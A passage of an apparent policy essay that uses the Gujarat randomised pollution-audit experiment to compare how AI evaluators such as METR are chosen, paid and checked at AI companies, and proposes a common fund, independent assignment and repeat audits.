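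Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports the results over two years. For the plants in the new system:

- the researchers assigned auditors at random
- a central fund paid every auditor the same fee, set high enough to cover an honest job
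- other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same period reported more honestly under the new one. The plants responded by polluting less, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

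The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one mattered. It also relied on simple measurements, since two technicians with the same instrument should get nearly the same reading from a chimney. Honest evaluators can read the same files at Anthropic and disagree, as METR's own team did, so a regulator would find it much harder to catch and penalise a lenient AI auditor.

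Even so, comparing the arrangements is useful.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random | Anthropic | The company |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | METR's donors, though Anthropic provides free use of its models | Not specified, but presumably the company |
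| Does anyone repeat the work? | Rarely | Yes, for a random sample | Not so far, and the redactions make it difficult | Not specified |

By these measures, METR is in a better position at Anthropic than auditors were under the old system because no fee is at stake, but Anthropic still decides who comes in and whether they stay. The accord's auditors seem worse off. If each company hires and pays its own auditor, and only the company's board reads the result, the arrangement will be the same as the one that produced the 7% figure.

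Changing this would not always require a new law. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and someone they don't control could assign the auditors. Random assignment would be hard at first because so few people are qualified, and a company would reasonably want to vet anyone who could see its weights. The company could be allowed to reject a candidate on security grounds but not to choose the replacement. A second evaluator with full access to the redacted evidence could repeat a sample of the work, say one finding in five, and publish only whether it reached the same answer. Readers still wouldn't see the evidence, but the first auditor would know that another evaluator would.
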